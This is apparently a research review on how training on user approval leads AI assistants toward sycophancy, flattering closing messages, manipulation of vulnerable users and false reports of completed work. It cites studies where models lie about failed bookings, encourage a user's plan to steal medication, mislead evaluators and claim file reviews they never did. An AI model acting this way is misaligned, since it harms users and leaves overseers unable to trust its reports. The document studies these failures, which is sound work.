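A closing message can also compliment the user. In *Silicon sycophants* (1997), B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass tested how praise from a computer affects the person using it, and whether the praise has to be believable. They had 41 people work on a cooperative task with a computer. One group received praise they believed was sincere, another received praise they knew was unrelated to their performance, and a third received only generic feedback.

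People in the third group felt better than those who received generic feedback, thought they had performed better, and rated both the interaction and the computer more highly. Their responses were similar to those of people who believed the praise. Knowing that the compliments were empty seems to have made little difference, although groups of about 14 people are too small to rule out an effect.

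This result casts some doubt on the idea that users would lower an inflated rating once they learned what had inflated it. Fogg and Nass's participants had the relevant information all along and gave the higher rating anyway. Some of the increase may have been deserved if they enjoyed the task more, but enjoyment can't explain why they would have performed better, as they thought they had. A notice such as "this assistant tends to compliment its users" might therefore leave most of the inflation in place. To correct for the compliment, users would have to think about it while rating the assistant and decide how much it had influenced them.

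Lee (2008), in *Flattery may get computers somewhere, sometimes*, found narrower effects. Participants played a trivia game with a computer that they knew might give wrong answers. Some received only factual comments, and others also received praise for their performance. The computer used either text with a cartoon character or synthetic speech. Praise improved people's impressions of the computer and their ratings of its performance, but only with the text and character, and only among women.

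Effects found only in certain groups are often due to chance, and neither restriction can safely be assumed to apply to modern assistants. Synthetic speech in 2008 sounded mechanical, which may have made compliments seem absurd, and current voice assistants sound much more human. Most text assistants have no cartoon character, but they write fluently and can praise something specific that the user did. It is hard to tell from either experiment whether this makes people more receptive to praise or more tired of it.

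Lee also found that praise made participants more suspicious that the computer's feedback was wrong, and less likely to follow its suggestions. A compliment can therefore raise a rating while lowering trust. The user might give the budget session an 8 instead of a 7 because the assistant called them "impressively disciplined", and then check the insurance figure because the compliment seemed excessive. A company that saw only the ratings would conclude that users liked the praise and would not notice that they had begun to doubt the assistant.

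### Tartan's goodbye

The Alexa Prize provides real users' ratings of a chatbot with a scripted ending. In this Amazon competition, university teams build chatbots that talk to the public through Alexa devices, and users rate each conversation from 1 to 5. *Tartan* (Larionov, Kaden and colleagues, 2018) describes Carnegie Mellon University's entry. The rules required a bot to stop talking at once when Amazon's software detected that the user wanted to leave, but the software often missed this, and users had trouble leaving. The team therefore wrote a script for such cases, in which the bot asked "Would you like to stop?" and, if the user agreed, exchanged pleasantries before ending the conversation.

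Conversations that ended with the script received ratings 11 percent higher than those that Amazon's software cut off, or about a third of a point for a conversation that would otherwise have scored 3. Larionov and colleagues doubted that the script improved the conversation itself. They thought users' opinions were fleeting and a positive ending made the whole exchange seem better and more natural, an explanation close to the peak-end rule.

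The team concluded that the goodbye caused the difference because the two sets of conversations were "otherwise indistinguishable". But nobody assigned the endings at random. Amazon's software responded to users who clearly told the bot to stop, some of whom may have been annoyed. Users who received the team's goodbye had hinted at leaving in some other way, and may have been more polite or patient. The same paper shows how much such differences can matter. Users who said at the start that they were in a great mood gave ratings more than 1.4 points higher than users who said they were unhappy. Conversations in which the user agreed with the bot at least once had ratings 9 percent higher than those in which the user disagreed at least once, a gap almost as large as the one the team attributed to its goodbye.

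Part of the script's 11 percent may also have been deserved. The script combined pleasantries with an offer to stop, and a bot that notices someone trying to leave and offers to stop is more useful than one that keeps talking. The team could have separated the two effects by having the bot ask everyone whether they wanted to stop, then adding the pleasantries for a random half of those who said yes. Tartan's developers wrote its goodbye themselves, whereas some later models learned to say goodbye from users' ratings.

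## The first assistants trained on users' approval, 2023–2025

An assistant can learn a habit like Tartan's goodbye without anyone scripting it, as long as the people who judge its responses tend to like it. Developers trained most assistants of the early 2020s with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of responses. The judges were mostly paid raters at first, and later sometimes users.

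### Agreement in the preference data

The first side effect researchers studied closely was sycophancy, or agreeing with or praising the user at the expense of accuracy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants commented more favorably on an argument when the user claimed to like it and less favorably when the user claimed to dislike it. They also gave way when a user questioned a correct answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 percent of questions.

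To find out whether human judgments had encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of responses from data used to train assistants to be helpful. People had already marked which response they preferred in each pair. GPT-4 compared the responses on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most influential features, and truthfulness also helped. No single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, so an agreeable response would win at most about 56 of 100 otherwise even comparisons. A reward model trained on many thousands of comparisons can learn this advantage, even though a human reader would hardly notice it.

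Sharma and colleagues also wrote persuasive responses that agreed with users' misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored these above a correction without an explanation 95 percent of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the false response, but for the hardest misconceptions the false response still won 45 percent of the time. Crowd workers also became less reliable at choosing the correction as the misconceptions got harder. They didn't hold the misconceptions and couldn't look anything up, so they were probably choosing what sounded convincing rather than what flattered them.

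Sycophancy also has sources other than human approval. The model that became Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during that training, but two kinds decreased when the researchers only used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses.

### Convincing evaluators without being right

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this kind of training makes people worse at judging an assistant's work. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the stories, they tried two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar answers and one on general preferences between chatbots. They rewarded the second model when its code passed the two easiest tests, because people checking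 code tended to write only a few simple tests.

They then hired 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students, who had ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators didn't know whether an output came from before or after training, and earned more for correct judgments.

| Task | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after training |
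|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, specialized reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models became barely more accurate, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. After training, the first model supported wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. The second wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' own tests but failed more thorough ones. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they hadn't become lazier.

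In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code had cut the stories so short that, by their estimate, 86 to 88 percent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The code also left the stories out of the reward model's input entirely. Because the assistant had little chance of learning the right answers and the reward model couldn't have distinguished them from wrong ones, training could only make the answers sound more convincing.

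Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward model, using a newer assistant and giving both models the missing text. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. When they used the newer assistant but left the text cut as it was originally, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model. The programming task had a milder version of the problem, with about a third of the prompts cut short, but they doubted this explained most of the programming result.

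Wen and colleagues defended their design in a response included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They argued that many companies have to shorten inputs to save computing power, and that people short of time can't check a long article either.

These models still misled people, but the critique suggests that training favors persuasion mainly when better work can't earn a higher reward. An assistant making a household budget does have the bank statements, so it could learn to get the insurance figure right. But users who never check the figure, like the reward model that never saw the story, might give the same rating whether it was right or wrong. The assistant would then earn nothing extra for getting it right.

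### Simulated users in therapy and booking

An assistant may know a lot about a user, though it usually knows nothing about a paid rater. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied how training might lead an assistant to exploit what it knows about users. Partly for ethical reasons, a language model played each user in place of a real person and rated the assistant's responses from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as if they had received a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth a thumbs-down. They trained the assistant on both groups, then repeated the process with the new version. The assistant was a small Llama model from Meta that had already gone through safety training.

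In the therapy setting, users described a problem such as gambling, smoking or violence, and gave high ratings to responses that encouraged it. One user, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards, was thinking of taking medication from work and selling it to pay for more cards. The trained assistant called her plan clever and told her how to avoid being noticed.

In the booking setting, users asked the assistant to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event. The booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see this, and they tended to give low ratings if the assistant mentioned an error. The assistant learned to tell them it had made the booking. In two other settings, it learned to agree with extreme political views and to play down the risks of things users were thinking of trying. These behaviors appeared within a few rounds of training, and larger models from Google developed similar ones.

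Most people who ask for help with an addiction presumably don't want encouragement to continue, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users, as few as 2 percent of whom rewarded harmful encouragement. The assistant learned to give those users harmful encouragement and gave the rest appropriate advice.

This kind of lever could easily go unnoticed in average ratings. If an assistant raises the ratings of 2 percent of its users by 3 points each, the overall average rises by only 0.06. But training rewards the full 3 points in every conversation where the lever works, so the assistant can learn it if there are enough such conversations. Standard tests may also miss it, since the assistant trained on the 2 percent mixture scored about the same as the original on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity.

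Two remedies had limited success. Adding ordinary safety data did little, even when it made up to three quarters of the training data. Having another language model remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the assistant from lying about reservations, but the assistant started talking users out of booking instead. It told one user who wanted tickets for an international film festival that watching so many subtitles could be tiring. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the work, Carroll (2024) compared this to whack-a-mole, because blocking one behavior leaves the incentive for another.

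### Did the assistant know whom to manipulate?

An important weakness of the 2 percent result is that, in the therapy setting, the assistant saw a short profile of each user. The profiles described users who rewarded harmful encouragement as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. A critic on LessWrong called the paper's claim that models learn to identify vulnerable users misleading, because the researchers had told the assistant which users were vulnerable.

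Carroll replied that the profile described the user as gullible but contained no instruction to manipulate them. A model with safety training is likely to be more careful with such a user, so the description might have slowed the learning. He admitted that including it was a poor choice and made the results harder to interpret.

Williams and colleagues then ran versions of the therapy experiment without the label. In one, the only clue was the user's favorite color. Users who liked red rewarded harmful encouragement, while those who liked blue did not, and the assistant learned to tell them apart faster than it had with the original profiles. In another, the assistant had no profile and had to rely on subtle differences in what users wrote. It struggled to distinguish them after one message but managed after two. In the hardest version, both kinds of users began with identical messages. The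 assistant behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with users who rewarded such behavior and in 20 percent of conversations with the others.

These results answer part of the objection, since a preference for red doesn't indicate gullibility. But half of the users in these versions rewarded harmful encouragement, so no version tested a small minority with no obvious clue to identify them. If only 2 percent of users reward manipulation, 49 would rate it poorly for each one who would rate it well. An assistant that couldn't tell them apart would usually be rated poorly for trying it. It would need a fairly reliable clue, though an assistant that remembers months of conversations may have one.

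Tests with simulated users also can't measure how many real people would reward such behavior. Williams and colleagues argue that some surely would, because people like to hear that they are right and often give feedback before the consequences appear. The booking result doesn't depend on a vulnerable minority, because no user could see that the tool had failed.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

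Five months later, OpenAI had a similar problem with real users. On April 25, 2025, it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Users complained that the new version was fawning, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. In its first explanation, OpenAI described the responses as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

For this update, the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, noted that OpenAI had never added a reward of this kind before, and he considered any use of thumbs-up data risky. OpenAI's second explanation, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, is that the changes weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

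A hypothetical example shows how this could happen. Suppose one response corrects the user, and scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on predicted thumbs. Another praises the user, and scores 6 and 9. If the main signal has a weight of 0.9 and the thumbs signal 0.1, the totals are

0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 5 = 7.7 for the correction

0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 9 = 6.3 for the praise

With equal weights, the correction gets 6.5 and the praise gets 7.5. The praise scores higher whenever the main signal's weight is below two thirds, even though the scores each signal gives the two responses haven't changed.

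Before the update was released, some testers felt that the model was slightly off, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI launched it anyway because users in a live trial had rated it well. Users' approval therefore affected both the model's training and the decision to release it.

How much of the flattery came from the thumbs data is less certain, because the update also changed how the model used memory and included more recent data. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial on its own but that together they may have caused the problem. The company didn't publish a comparison in which only the thumbs signal differed.

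### How Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye

Meta published such a comparison, by Han and colleagues, in 2025, using the "Love" (heart) reactions users leave on its chatbot's messages. They chose hearts partly because they were linked to continued use. Among new users, a 10-percentage-point higher rate of hearts on the first day was associated with 8 percent higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. This correlation doesn't show that prompting users to leave hearts makes them more likely to return.

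Han and colleagues trained three versions of the chatbot, differing only in the weight given to predicted hearts. They then randomly assigned real users to one of the three, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages that received a heart | 0.100% | 0.110% | 0.128% |
| Change in the rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
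| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in testing | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28 percent rise amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million messages. The 9.7 percent rise is less certain, since its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 7 to 187 extra hearts per million. But helpfulness fell by about 4 percent with the smaller weight and 16 percent with the larger one. The helpfulness scores reflect experts' preferences, so they don't directly measure how much worse off users were.

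The most visible change was that the two versions trained on hearts wrote more cheerfully and used more exclamation marks. They also ended their responses with about half as many follow-up questions. The rate of hearts rose most in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat. The version with the largest weight overused farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" and said goodbye repeatedly when one user typed gibberish. In another example, a response that scored well on predicted hearts answered a user's greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat.

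In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have received a heart. This may only be because users often gave a heart as they were leaving. But the chatbot could earn a higher score by saying goodbye, even to someone who had just arrived.

This is the clearest known case of a chatbot learning a closing message through training alone. Nobody at Meta wrote the farewell or asked the chatbot to use it, and the three versions differed only in how much weight training gave to hearts. Farewells became more common as that weight increased, and the training data show why they were rewarded. The GPT-4o update lacked this kind of comparison, and Williams and colleagues did not test real users.

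It is much less clear that the farewells worked. Han and colleagues don't report how many hearts the extra goodbyes received. Suppose that each was as effective as those in the training data, and so had twice the average chance of a heart. Goodbyes rose from 0.72 to 2.8 percent of responses, which would have raised the total number of hearts by about 2 percent. Most of the 28 percent rise must then have come from something else, probably the warmer tone. The research on endings gives some reason to expect a pleasant farewell to improve how people remember a conversation, but Meta's experiment didn't measure memory.

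Some of the extra hearts may also have been deserved. A person who wants comfort may be better off with a warmer reply, and someone who has finished may appreciate a chatbot that doesn't ask another question. A goodbye in reply to a greeting is harder to defend. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when a response also scores well for helpfulness, which should still allow a farewell when the user is ready to leave. They hadn't tested this, but they found giving hearts less weight prevented the repetitive goodbyes.

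### Competing for an audience

Companies also compare their assistants with their rivals', which gives them another reason to seek approval. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou of Stanford trained language models to compete for simulated audiences as sellers, election candidates and social media users. Despite instructions to stay truthful, the models became more deceptive as their results improved. Sales rose by 6.3 percent and deceptive marketing by 14.0 percent. In elections, vote share rose by 4.9 percent and disinformation by 22.3 percent. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5 percent and disinformation by 188.6 percent.

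Language models played the audiences, so the percentages may not apply to people. El and Zou also measured persuasion before a purchase or a vote, while users give a retrospective evaluation after the assistant has helped them. But the incentive is similar if a company keeps whichever assistant wins the most comparisons and the judges can't check the assistant's claims.

### Waiting for the outcome

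One possible remedy is to ask for feedback later. In the shopping experiment by Liang, Hu and colleagues, the chatbot trained on judgments made after a simulated outcome left far fewer people with regrets. The delay made lying about a product less likely to earn a good rating, because the simulated customer discovered the lie before giving one.

The same method should work against the booking assistant's lie, since a user who arrives at a restaurant without a reservation will probably withdraw the thumbs-up. It would work less well against the assistant that talked people out of booking, because a user who decides to skip the film festival may never find out that the tool had failed. A delay wouldn't expose a friendly goodbye either, because no later event proves it false, but the delay might still help if the goodbye's effect faded before the user gave a rating.

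In the budget session, a rating given after the insurance bill arrived would reflect the cost of the mistake. But the company would have to wait months for that rating, and by then many users would have forgotten the session or stopped using the assistant. Liang and colleagues avoided the wait by simulating the outcome, but this works only if the simulation includes the problem. A simulated year without the insurance bill would reward the faulty budget.

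### Sycophancy by 2026

Developers now treat sycophancy as a defect and test for it directly. OpenAI reported that GPT-5, released in August 2025, gave sycophantic replies to fewer than 6 percent of prompts designed to elicit them, down from 14.5 percent for the earlier model. Anthropic wrote in its January 2026 constitution that Claude should not flatter users or try to make them rely on it, but the document doesn't measure how Claude behaves.

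A low score on such a test is good evidence that a model doesn't flatter everyone, but weaker evidence that it doesn't flatter particular users, since the assistant that Williams and colleagues trained on the 2 percent mixture also looked normal. The tests also tend to check whether a model changes an answer or an opinion to please the user, so a model could pass them and still end every session with a warm farewell or a generous account of its own work.

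## Closing summaries that overstate the work done, 2025–2026

A false closing summary can convince the user that the assistant did things it never did. This matters more now that assistants work alone for long periods. An agent may spend hours opening files and running commands, then write a ten-line message. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes developers who hand over a task and come back to a report, which is often all they read before accepting the work. A user who gives a rating at that point is rating the report at least as much as the work.

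Overclaiming means reporting work that the agent's transcript shows it did not do. The transcript lists every command the agent ran and everything it read, so researchers can check for overclaiming without guessing what the agent intended or judging how good the work was.

### OverclaimBench

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., September 2026) introduced OverclaimBench, a set of five file-review tasks. Agents had to turn a software team's backlog into a planning brief, vet a collection of mathematical proofs, audit the security of a billing service, review a cloud infrastructure configuration, and decide whether a payments service was ready for release. All the tools worked, no files were missing, and every model could fit all of a task's files in its context, so agents had no technical reason to skip any. The prompts asked agents to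 explain how they had scoped the review and did not pressure them to lie.

The researchers ran twelve models 20 times on each task. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, which left 1,140 runs. The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent's tools returned at least one line that appeared in no other file. A language model then compared the agent's final message and saved report with the list of unopened files.

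Each task also contained one to four planted defects, such as a security flaw that an agent could find only by reading particular lines.

| What happened | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |
| Skipped files and didn't mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |

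Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9 percent of runs, and in 80.4 percent of those runs they misled the user, either by making a false claim or by not mentioning the gap. The rate of misleading users in incomplete runs ranged from 59 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna. When Opus 5 skipped files, it always either admitted this or falsely claimed a complete review. Grok-4.6 made a false claim in only 10 percent of its incomplete runs but did not mention the gap in another 66 percent. A test that counted only false claims would have ranked Grok as the most honest of the twelve models.

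More capable models were no less likely to write misleading reports about incomplete reviews. In another 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents, extra copies of a model that take on part of a task. Agents that had to use them covered more files, but when the review was still incomplete, 83 to 100 percent of reports were misleading, depending on the model.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened everything. Agents reported 83 percent of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 2 percent when they hadn't, so the difference came from the skipped reading rather than the claim itself. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, partly because many were reviewing the proofs, where the defects were hard to spot. But their users knew the review was incomplete and could look further.

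These rates apply to demanding tasks. The researchers used large collections of files because smaller ones didn't reliably produce overclaiming, and they developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against it. Nobody rated the reports, so OverclaimBench measures how often overclaiming occurs but not how much it raises ratings.

### Why training might favor overclaiming

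Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward agents for appearing to finish a task. If a grader reads only the final message, an agent that reviews 31 of 40 files and admits it might score 6, while one that reviews 31 but claims all 40 might score 8, the same as an agent that reviewed all 40. On an easy task, the agent may as well do the work, but on a long and tedious one, a false claim takes much less effort.

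The training tasks may also have been too easy. If agents finished every task, then finishing a task and reporting it finished always occurred together in training, and the difference would appear only later, on harder work.

Some evidence supports the first explanation. OpenAI attributed false claims by its 2025 model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. It then trained the model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. But OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 models still misled in 93.6 percent of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs. Either the remedy didn't carry over to possible but tedious tasks, or something else was responsible.

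Smyth and colleagues did not test either explanation. A test would require training several copies of one model, varying only whether the grader could read the transcript and whether the tasks were hard enough that agents often left them unfinished. If graders who can't check the work are the cause, copies trained on hard tasks should overclaim much less when the grader can read the transcript. If easy tasks are the cause, copies trained only on those should overclaim on harder work whether or not the grader could read the transcript. Meta's comparison of three chatbots trained with different weights on users' hearts shows that a company can run this kind of experiment. To learn whether users' ratings have the same effect as automated graders, the experiment would also need a copy trained on those ratings.

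### Reports from real programming sessions

Yang and colleagues studied a public collection of developers' conversations with coding agents. They looked for cases in which a user challenged a claim in the agent's report and the agent then admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported. They sorted 339 such claims into four types and eleven subtypes, with some claims belonging to more than one type.

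| Type of claim | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | "Done", when the agent had sent the code to the wrong place |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | A list of 14 to-do items, when there were ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | A guess about why audio was silent, given as the established cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | A new version "deployed and healthy", when the health check covered the old one |

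Most of these reports exaggerated real work. The agent that wrote "Done" had merged the changes, and 225 tests had passed, but the code never reached the pull request the user had asked the agent to update. A user who saw the passing tests would have had little reason to doubt the rest of the report.

These cases include only what users noticed, so the researchers also checked a random sample of 435 reports against the records. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37 percent), and three or more in 57. The sessions came from developers who had agreed to make them public, so the figure may differ for private companies or people who don't program.

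An overclaim can also lower a rating if the user discovers it before giving the rating. Users sent a median of three more messages to deal with a disputed claim. They expressed dissatisfaction in 40 percent of their messages in these cases, compared with 18 percent in other sessions. Part of the difference is probably due to annoyance at software that still didn't work, rather than at the report.

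Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the agent's records. It caught 87 percent of the unfaithful claims, and 91 percent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. A developer could use such a detector in training, but Yang and colleagues warn that agents might learn to evade it. An agent could also avoid every false claim by saying less, so the researchers suggest comparing three reports of the same work: one overstated, one faithful, and one so cautious that it hides real progress. The work should get the same score each time, and only the faithful report should get full marks for reporting.

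### What users notice and remember

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and found 6,623 cases in which an agent had handled a task in a way the user didn't expect. Misrepresentation made up 17.3 percent of these cases. Most of the misrepresentation complaints, 679 in all, were about agents that reported actions they had never taken.

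People can only complain about failures they notice, so one study asked 73 experienced users to rate descriptions of failures by how serious they were and how easy they would be to notice. Failures rated as more serious tended to be rated as harder to notice (the rank correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61 across 23 types). Reporting actions the assistant never took was among the failures rated both serious and hard to notice.

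The same survey shows how little people may recall when they judge a long period of use. Before seeing any descriptions, participants tried to remember a time an agent had failed them, and only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, yet 13 of the 16 people who later read a description of it had experienced it. How often people mentioned a type of failure unprompted was almost unrelated to how many recognized it from a description. Mittal and colleagues asked only about failures, so their survey doesn't show whether people forget successes just as easily. If they do, an overall rating could depend heavily on what the assistant has just reminded them of.

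### What laboratories measure

Developers now publish their own measurements of misleading reports. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that the model's final account contradicted what it had done in 0.18 percent of training episodes, compared with 0.59 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 on the same kinds of tasks. The classifier used to detect these cases flags only clear-cut ones, so the true rates are probably higher.

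Anthropic also runs about 4,100 simulated sessions per model and separately scores false claims of completion, important omissions, and failure to disclose the model's own bad or lazy behavior. The new model made fewer false claims of completion than earlier ones, but scored about the same as other recent models on both kinds of omission. This is what we would expect if training had discouraged false statements more effectively than omissions, though the card doesn't establish the cause.

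OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of misleading final messages in coding tasks, including false claims about completed actions and checks. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, misled four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. When a task needed a web search but the search tool was unavailable, Sol was ten times as likely as Astra not to admit that it couldn't search. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and left out the instructions its products normally include to discourage it, so the coding test doesn't estimate how often users encounter the problem. In its monitoring, OpenAI classifies overclaiming success as a low-severity misalignment.

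Measured rates of overstatement can depend heavily on the test. According to Digital Applied (2026), a technology website, Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 gives a 4.6 percent rate of dishonest code summaries, down from 65.2 percent for Sonnet 4.6. Yet on OverclaimBench, Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 74 percent of its incomplete runs. A model may accurately describe the code it wrote and still exaggerate how much it read.

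### False claims, omissions and flattering selections

A closing summary can inflate a user's rating even if it states nothing false and omits nothing the user needs. Suppose an assistant helping a user set up a budget fails twice to import a bank statement, wasting 20 minutes of the user's time. The user doesn't need to know this to use the budget, but it is relevant to how good the session was. A closing message that lists every success and skips the failed imports makes the session look better than it was.

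Researchers have counted false claims and omissions, but none of these studies counted flattering selections of true statements. The nearest figure is from Mittal and colleagues, who found 33 complaints about agents that judged their own work too generously. That is half a percent of all the failures they found, but users are unlikely to complain about a summary when every statement in it is true.

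One way to measure selection would be to list the good and bad events in a session and compare how many of each the summary mentions. If five things went well and five went badly, and the summary includes all of the good ones and one bad one, the imbalance is

5/5 − 1/5 = 0.8

A balanced summary would score close to 0. Deciding which events belong on the list is difficult, since catching a duplicate rent payment matters more than fixing a column heading.

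Spotting an overstated summary takes someone who knows what it left out. Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 compare a draft of the system card's alignment section with the company's internal discussions. Mythos 5 found that the figures it checked were correct and said its reservations concerned "selection rather than accuracy". For example, the draft's list of weaknesses in the testing omitted some that staff had identified. Anthropic agreed with the broad conclusions but defended its choices. A reader with only the published card could not have raised these objections.

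### Feeling faster while working slower

Users can overrate an assistant even if nobody is trying to impress them. In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. For each of 246 tasks, METR randomly decided whether the developers could use AI tools. They expected AI to reduce their working time by 24 percent, and afterwards believed it had reduced it by 20 percent. In fact, tasks took 19 percent longer with AI.

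METR did not vary what the tools told the developers, and some closing messages may have been flattering. But the developers had expected a similar benefit before they started, so the messages probably don't explain most of their error. The developers may have noticed that they typed less and overlooked the time they spent waiting and correcting. A developer who found the work less tiring could also reasonably be glad to have used AI, even after learning that it was slower.

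The slowdown is probably out of date. In February 2026, METR reported a follow-up in which developers from the first trial took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and newly recruited developers took 4 percent less. Both confidence intervals included zero. Many developers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which probably made the benefit look too small, and METR decided to redesign the experiment. The original trial is still good evidence that people can misjudge whether AI is saving them time. An assistant that tells such a user "this saved you hours" confirms what the user already believes.

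### Year-end recaps

Some products also summarize months of use. In December 2025, OpenAI released "Your Year with ChatGPT", modeled on Spotify's yearly listening recap. It showed users statistics and themes from their conversations, gave them an award based on how they used the chatbot, and generated a poem and a picture about their year.

A recap of what people did with ChatGPT comes from the product they may later have to judge. It can be accurate and still flattering, because it highlights what they did and leaves out the chatbot's wrong answers. Since people recall few specific events from a long period, a recap could supply many of the examples they use when they answer a survey about whether the chatbot has been good for them.

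No published experiment appears to have tested this. Comparing people who did and didn't open the recap wouldn't settle it, since enthusiastic users are more likely to look. OpenAI could instead randomly assign eligible users to see the recap either before or after a survey. A third group could get a version that also listed the answers they had marked as bad.

### Two closing messages for the budget

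Suppose the user with the household budget uploaded bank statements for January, February and March. The transcript shows that the assistant opened only the first two and entered $10 a month for insurance as a guess. The $1,200 insurance payment is in the March statement. An accurate closing message might be:

> The budget is ready apart from the insurance. I read the January and February statements but didn't open March. I found a duplicate rent payment in February, so you could ask your landlord for a refund. The $10 a month for insurance is my guess, so it's worth checking against your bill before you rely on the totals.

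An inflated one might be:

> Your budget is complete! I went through all three statements and caught a duplicate payment that could have cost you a month's rent. Every regular bill is in the plan. You stayed focused for 90 minutes, and it shows.

The claim about all three statements is false, and so is "complete". The message also omits the guess. "Every regular bill has its place" is literally true, because the spreadsheet has a row for insurance. Both messages mention the duplicate payment, but the inflated one dwells on what it could have cost. It also ends with praise, which may affect how the user remembers the session.

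After the accurate message, the user might correct the insurance figure, and the reported and informed ratings might both be about 7. After the inflated message, the user reports an 8, while the informed rating stays at 5.

The inflated message is risky for the assistant if users check. Suppose a user who discovers the false claim before rating gives the session a 3, and a share p of users do so. The average rating is then

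8(1 − p) + 3p = 8 − 5p

This is higher than 7 as long as fewer than one user in five finds out in time. The false claim also makes discovery less likely, because a user who believes the assistant read the March statement has little reason to open it.

A company could measure how much the false claims and the praise each add to users' ratings by varying the two separately at random, then asking users to rate again after they have seen the March statement.

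## Reassurance that reliance is healthy, 2025–2026

Besides describing its own work in a closing summary, an assistant can comment on the user's habits, which may affect how the user later judges months of use. Suppose the user with the household budget now comes back every evening to ask whether they can afford something, and one night they ask, "Do I rely on you too much?" The assistant could reply, "Not at all. Checking in every day is a healthy habit, and lots of people do it." If they take a survey the following week on whether the assistant has been good for them, they may repeat this as their own opinion.

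No published experiment appears to have isolated the effect of such reassurance on a user's later endorsement. The reasons to expect an effect come from older research on persuasion, dissonance and social norms.

### Why reassurance might work

The user may believe the assistant because it has taken part in every evening's conversation and has usually been right about the budget. In 1951 Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles but attributed them to sources the students either trusted or distrusted. Students were more likely to adopt the opinion of a trusted source. Four weeks later this difference had disappeared, apparently because the students remembered the claims but no longer connected them with their sources. Later studies found this delayed effect only under some conditions. If it applies here, a user who at first discounts the reassurance because the company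 profits from heavy use might later remember only the claim that their use is normal.

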